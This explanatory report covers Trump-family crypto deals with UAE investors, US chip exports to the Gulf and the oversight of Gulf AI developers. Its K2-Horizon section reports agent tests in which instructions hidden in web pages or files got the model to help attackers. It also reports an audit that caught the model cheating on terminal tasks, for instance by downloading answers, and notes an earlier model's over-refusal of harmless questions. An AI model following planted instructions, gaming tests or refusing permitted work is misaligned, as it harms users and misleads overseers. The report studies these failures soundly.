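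Binance's wallets still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. At a yield of 4 per cent, that would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million. The estimate is Bloomberg's, quoted in *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff. It is consistent with the family's stake of about 38 per cent given in a later lawsuit.

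If Aryam's 49 per cent carries the same right to interest, its share would be about $39 million a year. MGX's choice of coin would then have benefited a company backed by MGX's chairman. MGX said it had compared several stablecoins on suitability, backing assets and compliance history. Those are sensible criteria, but World Liberty had announced USD1 only weeks earlier, so the coin had almost no compliance history.

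The interest cost MGX little, since Binance held the coins instead of dollars. Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also had legal matters before the US government. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped a lawsuit against Binance in May 2025, and in October Trump pardoned Zhao, who had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain adequate money-laundering controls. Zhao says there was no deal. The White House says the Biden administration had prosecuted him as part of a war on cryptocurrency.

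### Evidence that the payments happened

The Journal relied on company documents and people familiar with the agreement, and a World Liberty spokesperson then confirmed to Weiss that the transaction had taken place. Trump's financial disclosure for 2025, which shows receipts rather than profits, offers some support. It listed $525 million from World Liberty token sales, $65 million from an equity sale and $196 million from a stablecoin transaction, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business*. Aryam is World Liberty's only known outside shareholder, so the $65 million was probably Trump's share of what Aryam paid.

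The Journal could not find out who received the second $250 million. It is also unclear whose money Aryam spent. A person familiar with the investment told the Journal that none of it came from G42, but that leaves open whether it was Tahnoon's own, his co-investors' or the state's. Whose money it was may be hard to establish even with the bank records, because Tahnoon directs both state funds and private companies.

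### Who was entitled to know

World Liberty kept the stake secret from the public for a year. In May 2025 Eric Trump declined to tell Fortune who the investors were, saying only that some were "pretty meaningful". In April 2025 the company's website listed a Trump entity as owning 60 per cent. That figure and Aryam's 49 per cent add up to 109 per cent, so the website was out of date, the shares had not yet changed hands, or the figures describe different companies.

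None of this was necessarily illegal, since private American companies do not normally have to disclose their shareholders. World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called it "ridiculous and un-American" to hold the company to a special standard, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*. He is right about the general rule, but World Liberty was unusual because it belonged partly to an incoming president and sold nearly half its shares to another country's national security adviser.

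The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign stakes in US businesses for national security risk, was one of the bodies with a stronger claim to the information than the public had. Most filings are voluntary, but a buyer backed by a foreign government may have to file if the business holds sensitive personal data. Democratic senators wrote to the Treasury about CFIUS and the World Liberty stake, citing the company's privacy policy. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, and there appears to be no public record of whether Aryam filed.

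A court may give the clearest answer about World Liberty's foreign ownership. Justin Sun, a crypto entrepreneur who says he put $45 million into the company's tokens, sued it in April 2026 for freezing them. Some companies have to tell a federal court where their owners are citizens, because this can decide whether the court may hear the case. World Liberty at first listed only Florida and later added the UAE, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence*. Sun wants the court to penalise the company for the delay, and a hearing is due on 10 December. World Liberty now argues that the court has no jurisdiction because there are foreign parties on both sides. Sun is not neutral, since the company is suing him for defamation, but a judge can compare the two filings without relying on his word.

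The officials who argued over the chip deal in spring 2025 also had good reason to want to know about Aryam. The Times found that some of them worried about conflicts of interest at the time. There is no public sign that they knew about Aryam, and if they didn't, they could not have asked Trump or Witkoff to step aside because of it.

### Whether the money changed chip policy

The Times interviewed more than 75 people and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. Its strongest material concerns Steve Witkoff. In early May 2025, a new proposal raised the planned number of chips from about 100,000 a year to 500,000. Several officials wanted the UAE to first promise to end military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Witkoff told senior White House officials that it was vital to finish the deal before Trump's trip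 to the Gulf, according to two people familiar with the matter. The Times also saw a text message in which a G42 executive praised Witkoff and said a company official was seeking his help with the Commerce Department.

The White House disputes this account. It says Witkoff was briefed on the chip talks but "did not participate" in them, and denies that G42 asked him for help with the Commerce Department. The distinction matters because federal ethics rules bar officials from participating in matters that could benefit their families. World Liberty said in May 2025 that Witkoff was selling his interest, but he still held an interest that August. The White House now says he has sold it.

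World Liberty says any link between the investment and chip policy is "100% false", and that neither Trump nor Witkoff had a role in the deal. Eric Trump says the deal gave neither side any influence over policy. David Warrington, then the White House counsel, said the president was not involved in business deals that would bear on his constitutional duties. President Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he did not know about the stake, and a person familiar with Tahnoon's investment said nobody had discussed it with the president.

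If that is true, Aryam's stake could not have influenced Trump directly in May 2025, though it could still have influenced people around him. He was more likely to have known about MGX's payment, which Zach Witkoff announced at a conference in Dubai two weeks before the chip deal.

The order of events does not show whether the investment influenced the US decision to let the UAE buy chips, because the UAE had sought them since the Biden administration and the new government had other reasons to agree. Sacks thought refusing Gulf money would send it to Chinese AI, and Nvidia wanted the sales. In March 2025 the UAE also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The $500 million crypto investment was small by comparison, but it went to the president's family and their partners.

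The UAE also benefited from the removal of a leading opponent, David Feith, a National Security Council official who wanted to restrict foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. Trump dismissed him and five colleagues in April 2025, after meeting the activist Laura Loomer. Loomer says her objections to Feith had nothing to do with the chip talks.

The Commerce Department authorised the same number of chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for G42, on the same day, and no Saudi state investor is known to own part of World Liberty. This suggests that G42 would have received some chips without Aryam's investment. The comparison is imperfect, because PIF put $2 billion into a fund run by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, in 2021. The UAE also got the July 2026 licence exemption and Saudi Arabia did not, though the UAE's part in the war with Iran is a credible reason for that.

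Senate Banking Democrats list ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the investment, and say these raise the "possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Some of the ten are weak evidence, because dropping Biden's chip limits affected many countries and the Securities and Exchange Commission ended cases against several crypto companies besides Binance. The list also leaves out setbacks for the UAE. The UAE wanted American approval for a factory run by TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and did not get it in the May 2025 deal. G42's first licence took months to arrive and covered far fewer chips than the draft deal would have given it.

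Other explanations therefore adequately account for the overall policy of selling chips to the Gulf, but they are less convincing on details such as why the proposed number of chips rose fivefold and why the United States asked for so few promises in return. If the crypto investment had an effect, it more likely influenced the size, speed and conditions of the deal than the decision to make one. Nobody has publicly shown such an effect, and testing for it would require the drafts and messages from those few weeks in spring 2025.

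### Requests without subpoenas

Congressional Democrats began asking for records about four months after Eric Trump signed the Aryam agreement, but before they knew about it. On 6 May 2025, Blumenthal (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, opened a preliminary inquiry into World Liberty's dealings with foreign governments, among other subjects. Nine days later, the company's lawyers replied that the company had taken rigorous care to follow the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Crypto Project Pushes Back on Senate Inquiry* (2025).

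After the Journal's report, Representative Ro Khanna, a member of the minority party, sent World Liberty a letter with 16 questions and asked for its agreements with Aryam by 1 March 2026. World Liberty could legally ignore the letter, which The Block's *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal* (2026) wrongly described as a House investigation. In June, five senior Democratic senators asked the Republican chairs of their committees to hold hearings, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

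In February 2026 House Oversight Democrats and colleagues also asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general, its internal watchdog, to examine the chip approvals. They wanted to know whether the decision came from the White House or the department, whether career experts had advised on it and whether any agency had objected. An unusual process would be stronger evidence of influence than another timeline. An inspector general can normally see a department's internal records, so the request could have produced evidence without a subpoena. The office does not appear to have published any findings.

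### The emoluments lawsuit

The US Constitution forbids federal office-holders to accept a present or "emolument" from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" without Congress's consent. On 22 October 2026 J. Benjamin Greenberg, a shareholder in the stablecoin company Circle, sued Trump, World Liberty, Steve Witkoff and four related companies under this clause. He wants the court to rule the Aryam and MGX deals unlawful and order the return of any unlawful profits. According to Financial Express' *Trump sued over $2 bn crypto deals*, the complaint attributes nearly $800 million of Trump's 2025 income to World Liberty, which roughly matches the sum of the three amounts in his disclosure.

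World Liberty says the claims have no merit, and the White House calls the suit frivolous, according to NDTV's *Trump's Crypto Firm Sued Over Alleged Profits From $2 Billion UAE-Linked Deal*. Greenberg is suing on Circle's behalf, although Circle says it did not authorise the case. He must first show standing, a legally recognised injury that entitles him to sue, according to Outlook India's *Trump, World Liberty Sued Over $2.5 Billion UAE Crypto Deals*. That could be difficult because he may have to argue that MGX would otherwise have used Circle's coin, when it could have paid Binance in dollars. Lawsuits over Trump's foreign business in his first term ended without a final ruling on what the clause means.

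If the case gets past standing, each deal has a different weakness. Aryam paid Trump family entities directly, but the defendants could argue that Tahnoon was investing privately and not for a foreign state. Trump was also not yet president when his son signed the Aryam agreement. The second $250 million fell due while he was in office, so who received it matters legally. MGX is easier to connect to the state, since Abu Dhabi's government was to fund its first deals, but the Trumps benefited from its payment only indirectly, through interest and a larger stablecoin business.

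### Subpoenas from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and were projected to hold at least 254 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Eye Trump's Crypto Fortune and Pentagon Deals*. From January they will control the committees and can subpoena records and testimony. Two days after the election, Blumenthal gave World Liberty until 4 January to produce documents voluntarily. His letter said the company had so far produced none, according to Goodman's *Top Senate oversight Democrat gears up for offensive against Trump-linked firms*. Robert Garcia, who expects to chair the House Oversight Committee, has told Trump's sons to preserve their records, according to IBTimes UK's *'Blatant Criminality'*.

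The White House has threatened to resist subpoenas. Its current counsel, Will Scharf, wrote to Garcia that subpoenas meant to harass officials would lack a legitimate legislative purpose and could be criminal. Legal experts called the claim about criminality dubious. The argument about legislative purpose is stronger, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that courts must examine carefully whether Congress needs a president's personal records to make law. That dispute, over records held by Trump's accountants, lasted more than three years.

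World Liberty will find it harder to refuse a subpoena than the White House will. The Senate can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a private company without going through the Justice Department, which answers to Trump. American banks could show where the second $250 million went. Aryam's Abu Dhabi company and MGX are largely beyond the Senate's reach, and so is Peng Xiao, who gave up his US citizenship. The other Aryam entity, which is in Delaware, and Edelman, an American lawyer, are easier to reach, although Edelman could claim legal privilege over some of what he knows.

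## Who checks the safety of AI built or hosted by state-linked firms

Congress can ask how the Gulf states got their chips, but it has no comparable way to find out whether the AI systems running on those chips are safe. Finding out requires independent safety oversight, meaning checks by people whom the developer, the owner and the host government cannot fire, overrule or prevent from publishing bad results. These people need access to the model, ideally including a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. Somebody must also have the power to stop a release.

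If an engineer at an Abu Dhabi health agency found that a G42 chatbot recommended dangerous drug doses in Arabic, the engineer would need G42's help to learn how often the fault occurred, because G42 would hold the model and the logs. Taking the story to a newspaper could lead to prosecution, and the officials who could suspend the chatbot answer to the same ruler as G42's chairman. The agency might well fix the fault at once, since the government would not want patients harmed, but nobody outside the state could force it to.

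### How capable the Gulf's own models are

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of 2023, and has since concentrated on smaller ones. G42 developed the Arabic model Jais with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which Abu Dhabi set up in 2019. The Saudi Data and AI Authority built ALLaM, another Arabic model, which Humain took over and uses in its chatbot. In Qatar, a state-backed research institute developed Fanar. Jais, ALLaM and Fanar are designed mainly to handle Arabic well, not to match the best American models.

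MBZUAI's K2 family is more ambitious. In November 2026 the university's K2 Team released six models, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), and compared the largest with three closed models and four other open ones, meaning models whose weights anyone can download.

| Test | K2-Horizon | Best other open model | Best closed model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (Elo rating) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,584 |
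| Multi-step use of software tools | 65.3% | 59.9% | 71.6% |
| Work in a computer terminal | 70.2% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 87.3% | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| Very hard expert questions | 32.0% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Research-level physics | 8.6% | 20.9% | 22.9% |

The gap of 143 Elo points on office tasks means a judge would prefer the closed model's work about 70 per cent of the time. The closed models in the table, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, were mid-range, and OpenAI and Anthropic already sold stronger models. In a separate comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 80.4 per cent of the terminal tasks and took fewer than half as many steps as K2-Horizon.

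K2-Horizon is therefore a good open model that is some way behind the frontier, especially in science. Someone who wanted an AI's help with a biological weapon would probably do better with an existing Chinese open model. For now, Gulf-made models add little to the risk of a catastrophe. The likelier harms are more ordinary, such as bad medical advice, slanted answers, or an AI agent that leaks a ministry's files. The frontier models in the region are American models running in Gulf data centres, and their developers' checks matter more than any local ones.

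### What G42 and TII signed in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies and institutes, including G42 and TII, agreed to the voluntary commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the UK government's announcement, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. They also promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in France, according to the copy of the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. Such a framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches them.

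G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, days before the French summit. TII does not appear to have published one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve frameworks, none of them from TII. IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu signed in Seoul and are missing too, so the problem is not specific to the Gulf. TII could reasonably argue that its recent models are too small to be dangerous, but it should make that argument in a framework, which could be short.

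MBZUAI was not among the sixteen signatories, and METR lists no framework from it. It has therefore promised less in writing than G42 has, although it probably makes the Gulf's most capable model.

### G42's safety framework

G42 monitors for two dangerous capabilities. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. G42 says on its website that it may later add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation.

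Testing starts with standard benchmarks. If a G42 model scores lower than another company's model that evaluators have found to be clearly below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This saves a small developer a lot of expensive work, but it relies on the benchmarks measuring the danger. The presumption will also stop applying as G42's models improve, because fewer higher-scoring models will be clearly below the threshold. If the first tests cannot rule out a problem, G42 promises deeper ones, in which testers fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), give it tools and try to overcome its refusals. They may also test in Arabic or Hindi, because safety training in English does not always carry over to other languages.

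The results determine which of four levels of protection a model needs against misuse and theft.

| Level | Against misuse | Against theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new safeguards | None needed; open release possible |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | Encryption, and several people must approve access |
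| 4 | Resists concerted attempts with state support | Maximum security |

G42 has committed to restricting the model's deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and to pausing work on making the model more capable if it cannot reach the required level against theft. These commitments are more specific than those of several better-known developers.

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all this. At the launch, G42 named its four members, all of whom work for the company: Andrew Jackson, chief responsible AI officer; Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI; Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk; and Martin Edelman, general counsel. Edelman also sits on the main boards of G42 and MGX. According to METR, the governance board investigates reported breaches and passes serious ones to G42's executive leadership committee. This process ends with management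 and gives the outside directors from Microsoft and Silver Lake no defined role in deciding whether to halt a model.

G42's framework ranked third of twelve in the most detailed comparison so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) marked the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. G42 scored 24 per cent, behind Anthropic's 34 and OpenAI's 33, and the median was 18. It scored 90 per cent for promising annual external audits, more than any other company, and 90 per cent for letting employees report concerns anonymously. It scored no more than 10 per cent for oversight by a board risk committee, as did eight other companies.

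Stelling and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest in their marking, since their organisation, the French non-profit SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. They also score what a company promises rather than what it does, and suggest that a company far from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to make because it faces less pressure to carry them out. G42 could respond to that concern by publishing the annual external reviews and transparency reports it promised. The first should have been ready by early 2026, but no review, report or updated framework appears to be public.

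Even a perfect audit would not cover surveillance, medical errors or political bias, because the auditor is to verify that G42 complies with the framework, which has no threshold for any of them. G42 also promises to give the Emirati government more detailed information than it gives its industry partners, and Stelling and colleagues scored the company at 90 per cent for information-sharing. But telling the government about a dangerous model is less of an outside check in Abu Dhabi than in most countries, because the state's national security adviser already chairs G42.

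### Safety tests with published results

The K2 papers seem to contain the most detailed safety results that any Gulf developer has published, including some unflattering ones. In September 2025, *K2-Think* (2025) reported that its reasoning model was nearly perfect on four of seven tests of refusing dangerous requests, but weak at recognising cyber and physical risks. That December, *K2-V2* (2025) reported that its model also refused so many harmless questions worded to look dangerous that it scored only 0.11 out of 1 on one set of them.

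For K2-Horizon, the team ran 88 sets of English chat tests with more than 16,000 questions and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra grade the answers. The largest model scored an average of 0.976 on refusing plainly harmful requests. It was less reliable at refusing to help with cyberattacks (0.760), and it refused about half of the hardest harmless questions. Compared with K2-V2, it refused far fewer harmless requests but was somewhat easier to trick.

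It did much worse as an agent with access to a browser, files and a command line. The team gave it 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones and compared it with three Chinese models.

| Result | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no usable help, direct malicious requests | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Gave no usable help, hidden instructions | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
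| Gave no usable help, all malicious tasks | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| Completed harmless tasks | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

In the hidden-instruction tasks, the user makes a harmless request and the attacker plants an instruction in a web page or file that the agent reads while doing the task. K2-Horizon fully refused in one of 40 cases. In 25 it gave the attacker at least partly usable help, and in 22 of those the help was substantial or complete. If a ministry used it to answer letters from the public, a hidden instruction in one letter could cause it to send out the others. The K2 team does not support unattended use of any of the six models as agents.

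*K2-Horizon* also includes the results of an audit for cheating, which few companies volunteer about their own products. The model made several attempts at each of 89 terminal tasks, and 500 attempts passed. A second AI model reviewed the passing attempts and flagged 24 as cheating, for instance because K2-Horizon had downloaded the answer from the internet.

These are still a developer's tests of its own model. The team ran each malicious task only once and used fixed prompts, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the model's replies. It also left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though biological weapons are the first item in G42's framework. That omission is serious for an open model, because users can train away its refusals and still draw on whatever it knows.

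Openness partly makes up for this. Anyone can download K2-Horizon, along with its training data and hundreds of intermediate versions, so researchers abroad can test it and publish the results without Abu Dhabi's permission. When K2-Think was released earlier, researchers at ETH Zurich disputed its mathematics scores within days, and a security company reported breaking its safeguards within hours. Outsiders therefore have access, freedom to publish and secure jobs, but they cannot stop a release. Once people have copied the weights, the university cannot recall them.

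Outsiders can test a closed system that G42 or Humain runs for a ministry only if the company gives them access, and government testers have not made up for this limit. The international network of AI safety institutes had ten founding members in 2024, none from the Gulf, and neither the British nor the American institute appears to have published a test of a Gulf model.

### Political content

A model can pass every safety test on weapons and hacking and still give its users a flattering picture of their government. The K2 team partly tested for this bias with four sets of 200 questions about the UAE. One set contained hostile requests about government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and infrastructure. K2-Horizon refused 99.5 per cent of them, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 96 per cent.

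The team thinks the Chinese models missed some harmful requests because they lacked regional context, which may be right. But the prompts matter more than the score, because the score doesn't distinguish refusing to help someone stalk a prince from refusing to write a satire about him, and a state-funded developer has an obvious reason to count both as harm.

Another set contained leading questions about controversial Emirati subjects, for which the team considered a balanced answer ideal. K2-Horizon refused 12 per cent, down from 29.5 per cent for the older K2-V2, and answered 71 per cent with complete neutrality. But balance is an odd standard for some questions. If a user asks whether the state imprisoned a particular critic, and it did, the accurate answer is yes.

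A better test would make the same request about many rulers. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, did something similar when it asked models to write critical flyers and poems and compared how often they refused across jurisdictions. According to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), products built on many major models could be inadvertently spreading some governments' restrictions on speech. A model can therefore refuse more requests to criticize a government without anyone in that government asking for this, which makes deliberate interference harder to prove.

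The most direct report of a request concerns an American model. In February 2026 Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* described a ChatGPT for the UAE that would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. A single unnamed source who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The companies had not settled the details. Amrani (2026) quoted a passage in which OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's own use, and wondered why the UAE did not use its own models, even if they were less advanced. Judging by the benchmark results above, one reason may be that officials want the better product.

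Other people in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, adapted to local law. It would tell users when content broke the rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. That notice is useful because a user who knows something is missing can look elsewhere. The law covers a lot of political speech. In September 2025, the Emirati media regulator warned that even using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without approval was a violation.

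A slanted answer is harder to deal with than a blocked one because users aren't told that it is slanted. OpenAI planned to fine-tune an existing model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. Fine-tuning can change how a model discusses one royal family without changing its answers on chemistry or tax law, so ordinary tests would miss the change. Officials who used such a model to summarise complaints or draft policy might never learn what it had softened.

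OpenAI's safety framework requires a new review when a change in deployment means an earlier safety report no longer reasonably applies. But the framework concerns severe harms such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a political adjustment to a model would probably not trigger a review. *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes OpenAI's programme for governments as "rooted in democratic values". OpenAI could support that description by publishing the instructions and a sample of the training examples for the Emirati version.

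### AI rules in the three states

The Gulf states have many AI strategies and ethics principles but few binding rules for developers. The UAE's 2024 charter on AI lists twelve principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight, but sets no penalties. Some binding UAE laws affect AI. The federal data protection law of 2021 limits what companies may do with personal information, but exempts government bodies and data held by the security services. A child online safety law that took effect in January 2026 puts duties on internet platforms. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, has had rules since 2023 for AI systems that process personal data, and its data protection commissioner enforces them.

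Saudi Arabia's Data and AI Authority issues the country's AI ethics principles, enforces its data protection law and promotes the AI industry. It also built the language model ALLaM. Until the model moved to Humain, a complaint that ALLaM had misused personal data would have required the authority to investigate itself. The move formally separated the roles of developer and regulator, but the crown prince chairs Humain and, as prime minister, heads the government to which the authority belongs. The authority can impose fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million) under the data protection law, but these powers do not cover dangerous capabilities.

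Qatar's cybersecurity agency has published guidelines on using AI securely. The country's central bank went further in 2024, issuing AI rules that it can enforce through the licences it grants to financial firms. A bank regulator that can refuse a new system has one of the powers a safety regulator would need, but only over banks.

None of the three states appears to have a law requiring developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, or to publish the results. Most countries have no such law either.

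### Whether European and American laws apply

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Open models that Europeans can download probably count, so TII and MBZUAI have some basic duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. Heavier duties on testing and reporting apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

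A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, or word fragment, of training data. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23.6 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which gives 2.4 × 10^24 operations. A smaller model in the family uses all of its 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on more data, which gives about 4.6 × 10^24. Falcon 180B was in the same range. These estimates leave out the compute used to produce K2-Horizon's synthetic training data, but the models still seem to fall below the EU's threshold.

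California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher and applies its fuller duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

| Law | Threshold for frontier duties | Models made in the Gulf | American frontier models hosted there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Basic duties only, on these estimates | Covered if offered in the EU |
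| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Below the threshold | Developer covered |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Below the threshold | Developer covered, from 2027 |

The Gulf's position could change quickly. If each of the 35,000 GB300 chips that the US government approved for G42 in 2025 sustained 10^15 operations a second, which is plausible, a training run using all of them could pass the EU threshold in a little over three days and California's in about 33. G42 would also need the engineers, the data and a reason to train such a large model. California's law might then apply if G42 did business in the state, but collecting a fine from a foreign government's institute, such as TII, would be difficult.

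When American models run in the Gulf, SB 53 places duties on the developer, not the data centre. OpenAI must publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from transfer by insiders or outsiders, which is a concern at a site that another government controls. The law also requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. It is unclear whether a version fine-tuned for Emirati officials would qualify, and OpenAI would make the initial decision.

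### The argument that a monarchy can act faster

A ruler who takes AI safety seriously can act faster than a divided legislature. California passed SB 53, an AI safety law, in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. The UAE could issue a decree requiring every developer to test for biological and cyber risks. In 2025 its cabinet created an office to draft laws with AI, and it expected AI to speed up the process by up to 70 per cent.

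The state could also enforce the order unusually well, because few companies in the country have enough chips to train a dangerous model and the state supplies their electricity. G42 gave up its Chinese investments within months when its access to American technology depended on doing so. In the United States, a company can fight a safety rule in court for years, and voluntary promises have proved fragile. Stelling and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from the third version of its policy.

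The three Gulf states have so far used this speed mainly to build data centres and adopt AI, not to regulate it. A decree is also easy to reverse. If a required test delayed a system that the leadership wanted, the office that ordered the test could waive it the same day, perhaps without telling anyone. California's SB 53 is weaker than many safety researchers wanted, but OpenAI cannot have it suspended just by asking the governor.

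This matters more for some risks than for others. Rulers have strong reasons to fear an epidemic or an attack on the power grid, so strict Emirati or Saudi rules on biological and cyber risks would be believable, and foreign inspectors could help confirm that firms follow them. Rulers have much less reason to restrict a model's pro-government output or its use by police to find critics, and in those cases the people who need protection have no say in the rules.

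## State ties to AI companies in the United States, China and Europe

Governments outside the Gulf are also closely tied to their AI industries. The US government is a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, a Chinese state fund can appoint a director at a ByteDance subsidiary, and France's public investment bank owns part of Mistral, the country's leading AI developer.

The table applies the five state roles to seven countries. Here an investor is a state with a minority stake and no control.

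| State | Owner | Customer | Regulator | Host | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | TII, part of G42 | Ministries, security bodies | Few binding AI rules | Stargate UAE | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Ministries | Few binding AI rules | Humain's sites | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
| Qatar | Qai | Ministries | Mainly in finance | Planned with Brookfield | Anthropic, xAI |
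| United States | No frontier developer | Pentagon, civilian agencies | Export controls, state safety laws | Yes | Intel, but no frontier developer |
| China | State labs, special shares in private firms | Ministries, police | Clears public chatbots | Yes | Zhipu and others |
| France | No | Armed forces, agencies | Jointly with the EU | Planned campus near Paris | Mistral |
| Norway | No leading developer | Agencies | Largely follows EU rules | Yes | Small stakes in listed companies |

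The state fills all five roles in China and four in France, so the Gulf differs in who fills them rather than in how many are filled. In France, the armed forces ministry buys from Mistral, the public bank invests in it, an independent authority enforces data protection law, and a court can overrule any of them. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon, the ruler's brother, holds a senior position in most of these roles.

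### American government stakes

The US government used to take shares in companies mainly during wars and financial crises, and usually with the approval of Congress. Since January 2025 it has invested $26.5 billion in 29 deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*. By December 2026 it held stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress did not approve this programme, and it is unclear how the government will track what it owns.

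Intel is the US government's largest holding. In August 2025 President Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that Tan had agreed to give the government about 10 per cent of the company. The government paid $8.9 billion and got no board seat. According to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026), the stake was worth $42 billion by July 2026. The investment is formally passive, but the president had shown that he could threaten the chief executive's job even before the government owned any shares.

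Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The comparison would fit Nvidia especially well. CBS News cites a report that Trump was considering a government stake in it, though he has said he worried about the legal issues. The government already receives part of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for allowing them, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. If it also owned shares, it would profit from allowing Nvidia to sell chips to G42, while its own officials assessed the security risk of those sales.

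The US government does not own part of OpenAI or Anthropic. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump told TIME "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that he hoped the government would not take them. By then, Michael had played a central part in a dispute that showed how much the government could do to an AI company without owning any of it.

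### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of stopping it.

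In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the label would imply that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that it is essential.

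The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about who should set military policy. Hegseth said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, and many people would agree that an elected government should make these decisions, not a private company. The Pentagon could have acted on this argument by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic offered to help it switch.

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

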